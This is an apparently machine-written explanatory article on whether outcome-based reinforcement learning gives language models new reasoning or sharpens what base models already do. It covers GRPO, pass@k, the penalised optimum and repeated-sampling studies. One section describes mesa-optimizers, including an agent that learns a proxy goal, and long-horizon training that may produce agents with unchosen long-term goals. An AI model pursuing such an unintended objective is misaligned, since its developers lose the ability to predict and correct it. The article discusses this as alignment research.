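# Does outcome-based reinforcement learning create new search in language models, or sharpen what the base model already does?

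## How outcome-based reinforcement learning works, and the competing accounts of what it adds

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a *chain of thought*, before it gives an answer, often at great length. Developers make one in two stages. They first train a neural network to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which produces the *base model*. They then give it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and train it to make the chains of thought that led to correct final answers more likely. This second stage is outcome-based reinforcement learning (research papers usually write RLVR, for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards").

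The second stage greatly raises scores on hard problems, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the training makes a model reliably produce reasoning that it could already produce occasionally. Others think it gives the model new ways to solve problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) described the question as still debated.

### One training step

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities along the way:

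$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A base model is best pictured as a spread of possible answers, some right and many wrong. Its chance of solving a given problem in one try is the total probability of all the answers that end correctly. If that chance is 3% for some competition problem, whether the model "can" solve it has no clear meaning until someone fixes the number of tries, and much of the dispute depends on that number.

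Reinforcement learning changes the spread. A common algorithm for the job is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The training program samples a group of $G$ answers to one question from the current model. A checker compares each final answer with the known solution and returns a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. Each answer then gets an *advantage*, which is its reward measured against its own group:

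$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

The program adjusts the network's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose 4 out of 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87, so training reinforces a correct answer much more strongly when correct answers are rare.

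Every token in an answer also receives the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a solution that ended well gets as much reinforcement as the step that solved the problem. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate how well a half-finished answer is going. GRPO drops that network, which saves memory. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO usually needs more samples per question as a result, because it judges each answer only against the rest of its group. To keep the updates small, a clipping rule removes the incentive to move an answer's probability past a set ratio in one update, and a penalty term grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy.

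Under this formula, if all 16 answers are wrong, the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 contains a correct answer only about 15% of the time. At one in ten thousand, it does so about once in 600 groups. Training can only reinforce what the model has written. That doesn't rule out new behavior, because the model changes during training and its later samples come from the changed model.

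### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The debate grew quickly after January 2025, when *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described R1-Zero, a model that had learned to reason with almost no human examples. Until then, developers usually fine-tuned a base model on worked solutions before applying reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek team skipped the worked solutions for R1-Zero, on the hypothesis that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model explored. Applying outcome-based reinforcement learning directly to a base model is now called *zero-RL*.

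The team started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They used a short template to instruct the model to reason before answering. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to putting the reasoning and answer inside the right tags. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million graded answers over 10,400 steps.

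On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, the average accuracy of a single answer rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 sampled answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The chains of thought grew longer throughout training and came to include more checking and more attempts at alternative approaches, including the much-quoted "aha moment".

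At step 8,200 of the run, the team doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped, so some of the headline gain came from allowing longer answers. The team also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. The penalty for drifting from that copy therefore slowed the model's movement away from the base model but did not tie the final model to it.

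(The better-known R1, released alongside, went through several rounds of fine-tuning on worked examples and other data as well. It scored 79.8% on the same exam, hardly more than R1-Zero, and it is a much less clean test of what reinforcement learning does by itself.)

The DeepSeek team's own explanation partly supports each account. In the introduction, they hypothesise that unrestricted reinforcement learning encourages "novel reasoning capabilities". In an appendix, they note that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. They say this exposure enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, so reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen the good ones. This second explanation is close to the view that the base model already had the reasoning.

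### Counting what a model can solve

Researchers separate how often a model succeeds from whether it ever does by using *pass@k*, a measure taken from work on computer code. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, so *pass@1* is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Averaged over a set of problems, pass@k gives the model's *coverage*, the share of problems it solves at least once in $k$ tries. Coverage can be much higher with many samples than with one. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

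Drawing exactly $k$ samples and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number $n$, counted the correct ones, $c$, and asked what share of all possible selections of $k$ from those $n$ would contain at least one success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If two of ten samples are correct and $k = 5$, there are 252 ways to choose five samples, and 56 of them include neither correct one. The estimated chance that at least one of five samples is correct is therefore $1 - 56/252$, or 0.78. Calculating it from the observed success rate of 20% instead gives $1 - 0.8^5$, or 0.67. This second method uses 20% as the exact success rate, although ten samples give only a rough estimate of it, and its result is too low on average.

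Pass@k can also be misleading. It assumes that somebody can recognise the correct answer among the $k$, so it measures whether the model produces a correct answer at all, not what a user would get. In mathematics, a wrong derivation can produce the right number, and this is more likely to affect the score when the model gets hundreds of tries. The result also depends on *temperature*, a setting that makes sampling more or less random. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single try and 0.8 for a hundred, because a hundred near-identical answers are only slightly more likely than one to include a correct answer. A base model and its trained version may do best at different temperatures.

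Training can also raise pass@1 while lowering coverage. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training lifts the first to 90% and drops the second to zero, so average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 tries per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of polarisation to explain why base models overtook their trained versions at large $k$ in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

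### Sharpening, composition, or a new search procedure

On the simplest account of the gains, called *sharpening*, training raises the probability of successful outputs that the base model already produces at a measurable rate, and does nothing else important. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, gave a similar explanation. It reported that applying reinforcement learning to a model already tuned on worked solutions improved the accuracy of a majority vote but not pass@k. It concluded that the gain seemed to come from promoting correct answers that already ranked near the top, "rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities". It also noted that its set-up might explain the result, since the training reused questions from the earlier tuning stage and used a simple sampling method. Yue and colleagues later made the fullest case for sharpening, arguing that the reasoning of the trained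 models they tested was already present in the base models.

If sharpening is right, a trained model's lead over the base model should shrink as the number of samples $k$ grows, its solutions should have fairly high probability under the base model, and concentrating the base model's output distribution without training should recover much of the gain. The definition specifies a "measurable rate" because, as Yue and colleagues point out, even random tokens would spell out a correct proof given an astronomical number of tries. The claim is therefore meaningful only for a number of samples that someone could actually draw.

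On the *composition* account, training joins skills the base model already has into longer procedures that it almost never produces whole. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that takes five steps, where the base model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, that probability rises to $0.7^5 \approx 0.168$, about seventy times higher, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

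Wang and colleagues count this as a new ability because they define ability by whether a model solves the problem within a given amount of sampling. They treat a problem as out of reach when the success rate is below about 0.023, roughly the highest rate that is still plausible after 128 failures in a row. But in their own example the rate is 0.0024, at which a batch of 128 samples would still contain a correct answer about 27% of the time. A batch of 1,024 would contain one about 92% of the time, so a researcher with that larger budget would call the same case sharpening.

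On a longer chain of ten steps, the base model succeeds about once in 170,000 tries, while the improved model still succeeds about once in 35. No ordinary number of samples would find the base model's success, so composition predicts new coverage specifically on long problems. It also predicts that success on the whole should follow from success on the parts, and that training should fail wherever the base model lacks a part it needs. The assumption of independent steps is a simplification, because an early mistake often spoils later steps, and a model that checks its work can recover from one.

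The strongest claim is that training creates a *new search procedure*, a way of generating and testing candidate solutions that neither the base model's samples nor a combination of its existing skills can explain. The inspiration comes from systems for Go and Atari games, where reinforcement learning produced strategies that nobody had shown the program. On this account, a trained model should solve problems that the base model can't solve at any feasible $k$, and should do so more often than its success rates on the separate steps would allow. One would also expect the procedure to work on unfamiliar kinds of problem, since a general method of search isn't tied to one subject.

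This is by far the hardest of the three to establish, because a researcher has to rule out the other two first. The review of earlier work in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes composition as observed in experiments, but leaves it unclear how far models can learn completely new skills. The accounts do not exclude one another, since a single training run could sharpen on easy problems and compose on long ones.

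### Search and optimizers

"Search" has a stricter meaning in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definitions. A system is an *optimizer* if it internally searches through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A chess program that examines possible moves and scores the resulting positions fits the definition. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well but isn't an optimizer, because a human designer did the searching for a shape that would work.

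Training is itself a search through possible settings of a network's weights, and Hubinger and colleagues call the algorithm that carries it out the *base optimizer*. (The term is unrelated to base models; here the base optimizer would be GRPO.) Usually that search produces a network of well-tuned rules of thumb. If it produces a network that runs a search of its own, the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the objective it searches by is its *mesa-objective*. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective. Training selects it only for producing good results on the training problems, so it may differ from the reward. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. The agent may learn to seek red things instead of doors, and nobody would notice the difference until it was tested with doors of another color.

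Why would training ever produce such a thing? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose the tasks come in $N$ kinds, each needing its own policy, and training has a total of $P$ bits of selection to spend. Building an internal search worth $x$ bits on each task costs $f(x)$, and training divides the remainder among the $N$ kinds, so each task gets

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

In an invented example, $P$ is 1,000 and a search worth 10 bits uses 400 of it. With 10 kinds of task, tuned rules alone give 100 bits per kind and the searching design gives 70. With 1,000 kinds, the rules give 1 bit per kind and the searching design gives 10.6. Search is therefore more useful when tasks are varied, and competition mathematics is fairly varied. The model is deliberately simple and doesn't cover whether gradual changes to the weights would ever produce the searching design.

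Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so good answers alone can't establish that it is one. It's also a separate question from which of the three accounts above is correct. A base model may have learned trial and error from the human writing it was trained to imitate, so sharpening alone could produce a model that searches reliably. And training could add a new procedure for testing candidate proofs without giving the model any objective beyond solving the problem it was given.

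Alignment researchers care about the answer because it affects where they should look for danger. If reinforcement learning mostly selects from what the base model already does, the base model's samples and training text are good guides to how the finished model will behave. If it builds new goal-directed machinery, they are poor guides, and the machinery could have an objective that nobody chose. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, makes a related distinction. It argues that a modest amount of reinforcement learning brings out a character the base model could already play, while a large amount on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods is likely to create coherent agents with long-term goals. In early 2024, Hubinger had put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 15% for training that selects a bad character and at 20 to 25% for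 long-horizon training. By November 2025, Hubinger thought that reinforcement learning was still largely bringing out existing characters, because developers had not yet done much long-horizon training.

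## Theory: what a model can learn from its own samples

Training a model only on its own attempts, each marked right or wrong, limits what it can learn. Some of these limits follow from the mathematics alone.

### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Take one question, and let $p$ be the model's chance of answering it correctly in one try. The change to the weights that raises $p$ fastest is

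$$\nabla p = \sum_y r(y)\,\pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y) \mid y \text{ correct}\right]$$

Here $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ is the direction that makes answer $y$ more probable. Wrong answers have zero reward, so they add nothing to the sum. The gradient is therefore the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ over correct answers, multiplied by $p$, so it gets weaker as correct answers get rarer.

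GRPO estimates this direction from a group of samples. If the samples are all wrong or all correct, every advantage is zero, and only the penalty for drifting from the reference model changes the weights. A group of $G$ samples therefore has nonzero advantages with probability $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the probability that a sample is correct.

The program could learn from failures alone by elimination if there were only a few possible answers, but a thousand-token proof has far too many alternatives. If the program scored each wrong answer −1 and did not subtract the mean, it would make those answers less probable and shift their probability to other texts. The rewards would not indicate which of those texts were better.

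### The best possible result under a penalty

Now suppose that training had unlimited samples and a network that could represent any distribution of answers. Training with a penalty for leaving the base model $\pi_0$ looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a multiplier $\lambda$. Setting the derivative for each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

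$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the total 1. The ideal trained model is therefore the base model with each answer reweighted by an exponential of its reward. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the base model succeeds with probability $c$, the new success rate is

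$$p^* = \frac{c\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - c + c\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

With $c = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of success by $e^{10}$, or about 22,026. The success rate rises from 1% to $220.26/221.25$, or about 99.55%. With the same $\beta$, a success rate of one in a million rises to only about 2%.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, derive some consequences of this formula. Correct answers keep their relative proportions, so if the base model wrote an algebraic solution twice as often as a geometric one, the ideal trained model would too. The ideal model's chance of success never falls on any question, so its pass@k can't fall either, at any $k$. Real trained models sometimes solve fewer problems than their base models when both get many tries. That loss has to come from practical limits of training, such as small groups of samples and a single set of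 weights for every question.

The formula also assumes that the reference copy stays fixed. R1-Zero's training replaced it repeatedly, and each replacement restarted the penalty from the new copy. In the ideal case with $\beta = 0.1$, two full rounds would each multiply an answer's odds by 22,026, together raising its probability from one in a million to 99.8%.

### Can training leave the base model's support?

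The *support* of a model is the set of texts to which it gives a probability above zero. In the formula, the base probability multiplies everything else, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero however high its reward. Removing the penalty doesn't change this, because a checker can't reward an answer that the model never writes. By this argument, reinforcement learning can only rearrange what is already in the base model.

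Taken literally, this argument is true but rules out almost nothing. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero because it uses exponentials. So, as Wu and colleagues point out, every finite text that the generation rules allow has some probability. The argument matters only if "never" means "too rarely to turn up in the samples".

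But then the conclusion depends on how many samples someone draws. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures and no successes, one can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 0.00037, or 1 in 2,700. If the true rate were at that limit, training would raise it to 89% under the formula above with $\beta = 0.1$. So a trained model could usually solve a problem that its base model had failed 8,192 times in a row, and reweighting alone could still explain it. The practical version of the argument is more persuasive in extreme cases. For example, Wu and colleagues consider it unlikely that this kind of training could unlock advanced reasoning in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

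The formula also treats each question separately, which I think is a more serious weakness. A real network answers every question with the same weights, so learning on problems it sometimes solves also changes its behavior on problems it never solves. The first success on a hard problem may come only after thousands of updates on easier ones. The effect can also be harmful, as Wang and colleagues found when training made some models worse at skills they had already mastered.

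### One improvement on problems of different lengths

A made-up example shows how much the number of steps matters. Suppose a solution works only if every step is right, and the base model gets each step right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Suppose training on easier material then raises that rate to 90%.

| Steps in the solution | Base model, one try | Trained model, one try | Base model, pass@256 | Groups of 16 base-model answers with at least one correct |
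|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 59% | nearly 100% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 35% | 79% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 12% | 1% | 0.06% |

A researcher who draws 256 samples from the base model on the ten-step problem will probably find a correct answer and call the improvement sharpening. On the 20-step problem, the same researcher will almost certainly find none and may report a new ability, even though the same change in the model produced both improvements. With about 82,000 samples, the base model would have a 95% chance of solving the 20-step problem too.

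The last column shows why the order of training matters. On the 20-step problem, only about one group in 1,700 contains a correct answer, so training on it directly would be nearly hopeless. On the ten-step problem, about one group in 11 does, which is enough to learn from, and the model's improvement on individual steps then carries over to the 20-step problem.

Real models show a similar decay with length. Wang and colleagues tested models on invented systems of algebra and found that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the number of operations grew. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps predicted its accuracy on the whole problem fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

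### The cost of learning in samples

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that improves without an answer key. It defines sharpening as shifting probability toward the responses the model itself scores most highly. In the paper's main case, the score is the log-probability of the whole response. The optimum is then proportional to $\pi_0(y)^{1 + 1/\beta}$, which makes probable responses more probable whether or not they are correct.

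Sharpening toward the model's own confidence differs from training on correct answers, and it can move a model in the opposite direction. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the base model gives the wrong one 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, self-sharpening raises the probability of the wrong response to 77%, while a reward for correctness raises that of the right one to 83%. Self-sharpening therefore helps only if the responses the model finds more probable tend to be correct. They often are. Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per question and kept the most probable one, which often beat the usual method of taking the most likely token at each step.

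They also prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed. The bound depends on the *coverage coefficient*, which is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the model's best-scoring response. If that response typically has a probability of one in a thousand, the coefficient is about a thousand. In the worst case, any method that only draws responses and reads their probabilities needs samples at least in proportion to this coefficient. Methods that deliberately explore can sometimes do better, if the set of possible models has enough structure to exploit.

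Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) analyse learning from an outside reward, which is closer to how reasoning models are trained, in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* Their coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the penalised optimum derived above raises the probability of any response relative to the base model. It is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance.

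Reward checks and samples can be counted separately. Ordinary methods sample from the current model until a good response appears, so both numbers can grow with the coverage coefficient. A method that seeks out informative responses can use far fewer reward checks. But the number of samples must still grow with the coefficient, up to a ceiling set by the penalty, unless the method checks a large share of all possible responses. In the proof, a single good response is hidden among many, and the learner must either search an enormous space of settings or keep sampling from the base model until that response appears.

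This gives the practical version of the support argument a firm basis, but only in a narrow setting. The theorem covers simplified models, comparable to a network in which only the last layer can change. The hard case also has just one prompt, so there are no easier questions to learn from. The theorem doesn't rule out the route from ten steps to 20 in the example above.

Foster and colleagues also show that it matters a lot whether a model explores by steps or by whole answers. A target model can be at most twice as likely as the base model to choose each token, and still be $2^H$ times as likely to write a particular response of $H$ tokens. In the 20-step example, training makes each correct step 1.5 times as likely and the whole solution about 3,300 times as likely. They give an algorithm that explores from partly finished answers, so its running time depends on the smaller, per-step ratio.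 It needs an extra assumption about the form of the optimum, and they regard it as a proof of concept. GRPO samples whole answers and scores them only at the end, so it doesn't get this benefit.

Even when correct answers do turn up, the reward has to reach the right steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* models this by letting a network choose one of several fixed skills at each step. What matters for each choice is a ratio:

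$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{final answer correct} \mid \text{this skill chosen})}{P(\text{final answer correct} \mid \text{another skill chosen})}$$

Training makes the choice more common if $\rho$ is above 1 and less common if it is below 1. If the right skill has a clear advantage at every step, the number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, much more slowly than exponentially.

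That result counts updates but not the draws needed for each one. For every update, the analysis redraws until a correct answer appears, which would take about 27,000 draws in the 20-step example. But if a wrong step spoils the final answer only half the time, the base model's success rate on 20 steps rises to $0.8^{20}$, or 1.2%, and its pass@256 is 95%.

On some problems, a partly correct solution has no useful advantage. In a parity problem, the learner must find which numbers in a list of +1s and −1s to multiply together. A wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time, so a correct choice about one number helps only if the choices about all the others are correct too. When the learner starts with random choices on a list of 20 numbers, the advantage of a correct choice is about one part in 524,000. Learning time grows exponentially with the length of the list.

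A weak base model can also send training in the wrong direction. In the paper's example, the prompt is 1 or 2, equally often, and the model writes two symbols, each a 1 or a 2. The checker always accepts "1, 1" but accepts "2, 2" only when the prompt was 1. Suppose the base model writes a 1 with probability 0.3 each time. It succeeds 30% of the time when it starts with 1 and $0.7 \times 0.5$, or 35%, of the time when it starts with 2, so training reinforces the 2. The model ends up always writing "2, 2", and its accuracy rises from 33.5% to 50%. The base model wrote "1, 1" 9% of the time, but training removed that answer. If the base model's probability of writing a 1 had been above one third, the same training would have reached 100% accuracy.

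### Training a model to chain attempts

So far, an attempt has meant one complete answer. But a chain of thought can contain several attempts, each followed by a check, and this gives reinforcement learning something else to improve. Setlur and Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University argue this in a blog post that tries to reconcile the sharpening account with the claim that training discovers new strategies.

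They accept that reinforcement learning often only sharpens what the base model already does, especially when answers are limited to less than about 8,000 tokens, the set of problems is narrow and rewards are right-or-wrong. Under those conditions, the easiest way to raise the reward is to repeat whatever has already worked. In their earlier experiments, models trained on outcomes alone rarely solved hard problems that the starting model had never solved in a large number of samples. Models rewarded for intermediate progress solved many more of them.

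They argue that training can go further when the model is better at checking answers than at producing them. Suppose each attempt fails with probability $f$, and the model can always identify a correct answer. Then $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $f^k$. With $f = 0.9$, the chance of at least one success is 10% with one attempt, 65% with ten, and 96% with 30. If the model can't check its work, extra attempts help little because it can't identify which answer to submit, so training has to improve the first guess.

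Wrong answers matter here after all. When a model stops after a mistake, a negative advantage makes every token in that answer less likely, including the token that ends the text. Some of the lost probability goes to continuing, for instance with "Wait" and another check. If longer answers then succeed more often, training reinforces them, and the chains grow. Fine-tuning on correct solutions has no such push against stopping early. (Under GRPO, this still requires a group with at least one success.)

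Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *e3* with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. One task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Checking an equation is much easier than finding one. As the researchers raised the length limit in training from 512 to 2,048 tokens, answers grew longer and accuracy rose. Models trained with the shorter limits also kept improving when given eight to 16 times as many tokens at test time.

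The other task was multiplying long numbers, where the model was poor at checking its work. Accuracy levelled off, and using 16 times more tokens at test time added no more than 2%. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's correct multiplications, which were full of intermediate checks, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time the answers grew longer and extra tokens helped. That fits the theory, but the worked examples may also have taught the model to multiply better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

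A cleaner test removed only the negative updates. On Countdown, the number of attempts per answer and the answer length then stopped growing, and accuracy was worse. The model also tried fewer different equations during training.

*e3* also gives direct evidence that practice on easy problems can help with hard ones. Setlur and colleagues trained one model on easy mathematics problems only and others on mixtures that included harder ones, all with a limit of 8,000 tokens. The model trained only on easy problems did best on the much harder 2025 AIME when given up to 32,000 tokens. Training on hard problems under a tight limit had made the other models less likely to attempt long solutions. The final recipe therefore starts with easy problems and raises the difficulty and the length limit together.

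A loop of guessing, checking and trying again is a kind of search. On Setlur and Kumar's account, the model already has the separate skills, and training teaches it to join them into chains that the starting model would rarely write. The resulting search is therefore a composition of existing skills.

The results of the full recipe are less decisive than the argument. Setlur and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-1.7B, which its developers had already tuned to reason, so they did not test a true base model. On the 2025 AIME, pass@1 rose from 35.5% to 43.8%, while pass@32 rose only from 65.2% to 67.2%. They take the gain at 32 samples as evidence of more than sharpening. But the gain shrank from 8.3 points with one sample to 2.0 with 32, much as one would expect from sharpening, and on an exam of 30 problems 2.0 points is less than one problem. On HMMT, another mathematics contest, the gain grew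 from 2.5 points with one sample to 4.6 with eight, then fell to 1.2 with 32.

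## Repeated sampling: comparing which problems the two models can solve

How much training adds depends on how often the base model already solves the problems that the trained model solves. Researchers can test this directly by drawing hundreds of answers to each problem from both models and comparing which problems each model solves at least once.

On a hypothetical test of 100 problems, the base model might solve each problem in 2% of attempts, while the trained model solves each of 60 problems in 90% of attempts and never solves the other 40.

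| Samples per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 46 | 60.5% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

With one sample, the trained model does 27 times better than the base model. The base model overtakes it at 46 samples and solves nearly every problem by 256, since $1 - 0.98^{256}$ is about 0.99. The trained model is the better choice for someone who needs one good answer, but training has left it unable to solve 40 problems that it could solve before.

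### Where the curves cross

Real models behave much like this. Yue and colleagues ran the largest early comparison. For mathematics, they used base models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They compared each with a version that other researchers had trained by zero-RL, using GRPO and rewarding only correct answers. Both models in each pair got the same prompts, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The six tests ranged from primary-school word problems to the 2024 AIME. The team drew 128 samples per problem on most tests and 1,024 on the smallest.

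With one sample per problem, the trained models solved more problems than their base models. The base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 samples. The same reversal occurred with Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models known for strong AIME scores, even though training had given them an initial lead of nearly 30 points on that exam.

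The pattern also appeared in programming and in geometry problems with pictures, although those comparisons started from models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions or to reason. An exception came from a separate experiment, in which Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different algorithms. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six trained versions stayed slightly ahead of the base model at 256 samples (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). Every model could solve nearly all of these problems, so the test could hardly have shown a large difference in either direction.

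All of these models are small compared with commercial systems. On the project's web page, Yue and colleagues say that they don't rule out a different result with larger models and more training data. In their talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, where the paper was a runner-up for best paper, they listed models of up to 72 billion parameters and a preliminary test of Magistral-Medium, a model from the French company Mistral that was close to the frontier in mid-2025. They reported the same conclusion for Magistral-Medium.

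### Are they the same solutions?

Two models can have equal coverage but solve very different sets of problems, so Yue and colleagues listed which problems each model had solved. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23. The trained model solved 20, which included one problem the starting model had missed and left out four it had solved.

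Another trained model, AceReason-Nemotron, seemed to be a counterexample. Its team reported that, with 64 samples, it solved four AIME problems that its starting model, a distilled version of Qwen, had failed. But when Yue and colleagues kept sampling from the starting model, it solved three of the four within 1,024 samples and the last after 5,120. Even so, users would not say a model could solve a problem if they had to read 5,000 solutions to find one correct answer.

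Solving the same problem doesn't require the same reasoning. To compare the reasoning itself, Yue and colleagues measured how surprising the trained model's answers were to the base model. Their measure was perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. A perplexity of 1.2 means that the base model gave each token a probability of about 1/1.2, or 83%, on a geometric average. The team took two AIME problems and drew 16 answers to each from both models. The trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so they looked like things that the base model would be especially likely to write.

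Two problems are a small sample, though a later version of the paper raised the number to ten. A worse weakness, which more problems wouldn't fix, is that perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens in a solution are routine. Suppose a 1,000-token answer depends on one idea to which the base model gives a probability of one in 10,000. That idea multiplies the perplexity by $10{,}000^{1/1000}$, or about 1.009, so an answer that would otherwise score 1.20 scores 1.21, a difference too small to notice on a graph. The test therefore shows that trained models write in the base model's usual manner, but it can't show that the base model would have had the decisive idea.

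Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's outputs less varied, which might explain the trained model's lower coverage. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as unpredictable, token by token, as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced randomness explains only part of the loss. However, the test controls only for token-level variety, and a model can vary its wording a great deal while always trying the same approach.

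Distillation gave a different result from reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning text, and the distilled model scored well above the base model at every number of samples. This makes the crossing more informative, because it shows that repeated sampling can detect an expansion in the problems a model can solve. But the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the training method. The team used already released models, so the distilled model and the one trained by reinforcement learning also differed in the amount and content of their training. The distilled model also learned from solutions by a far larger model, which could have passed on mathematical knowledge as well as ways of reasoning.

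### Lucky guesses

Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A base model's success at large $k$ might therefore come partly from wrong reasoning that happened to end in the right number.

To check whether the models were reaching correct answers by guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On the primary-school test, each model had 25 problems that it solved, but in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model produced at least one fully correct chain of thought for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18. Among the hardest of those, the base model had a valid solution to five out of six, not counting one ambiguous case, and the trained model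 to four out of six. The samples are small, but the base model showed no sign of guessing more than the trained one.

The crossing also appeared in programming, which is a better check because a program has to pass every test and is unlikely to do so by luck.

What counts as correct reasoning is less clear than these tallies suggest. The paper prints two of the base model's AIME solutions as correct. One answers a counting question about 900 residents who own various combinations of four things. After two failed attempts, the model writes down the right formula and gets the right answer, 73. But it adds four numbers to 1,924 when they make 2,024, and then it adds two others to 805 when they make 905. Both sums are too small by 100, and the formula subtracts one from the other, so the mistakes cancel. A lenient reader would credit the method, and a strict one would fail the solution. (The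 other printed solution is sound.)

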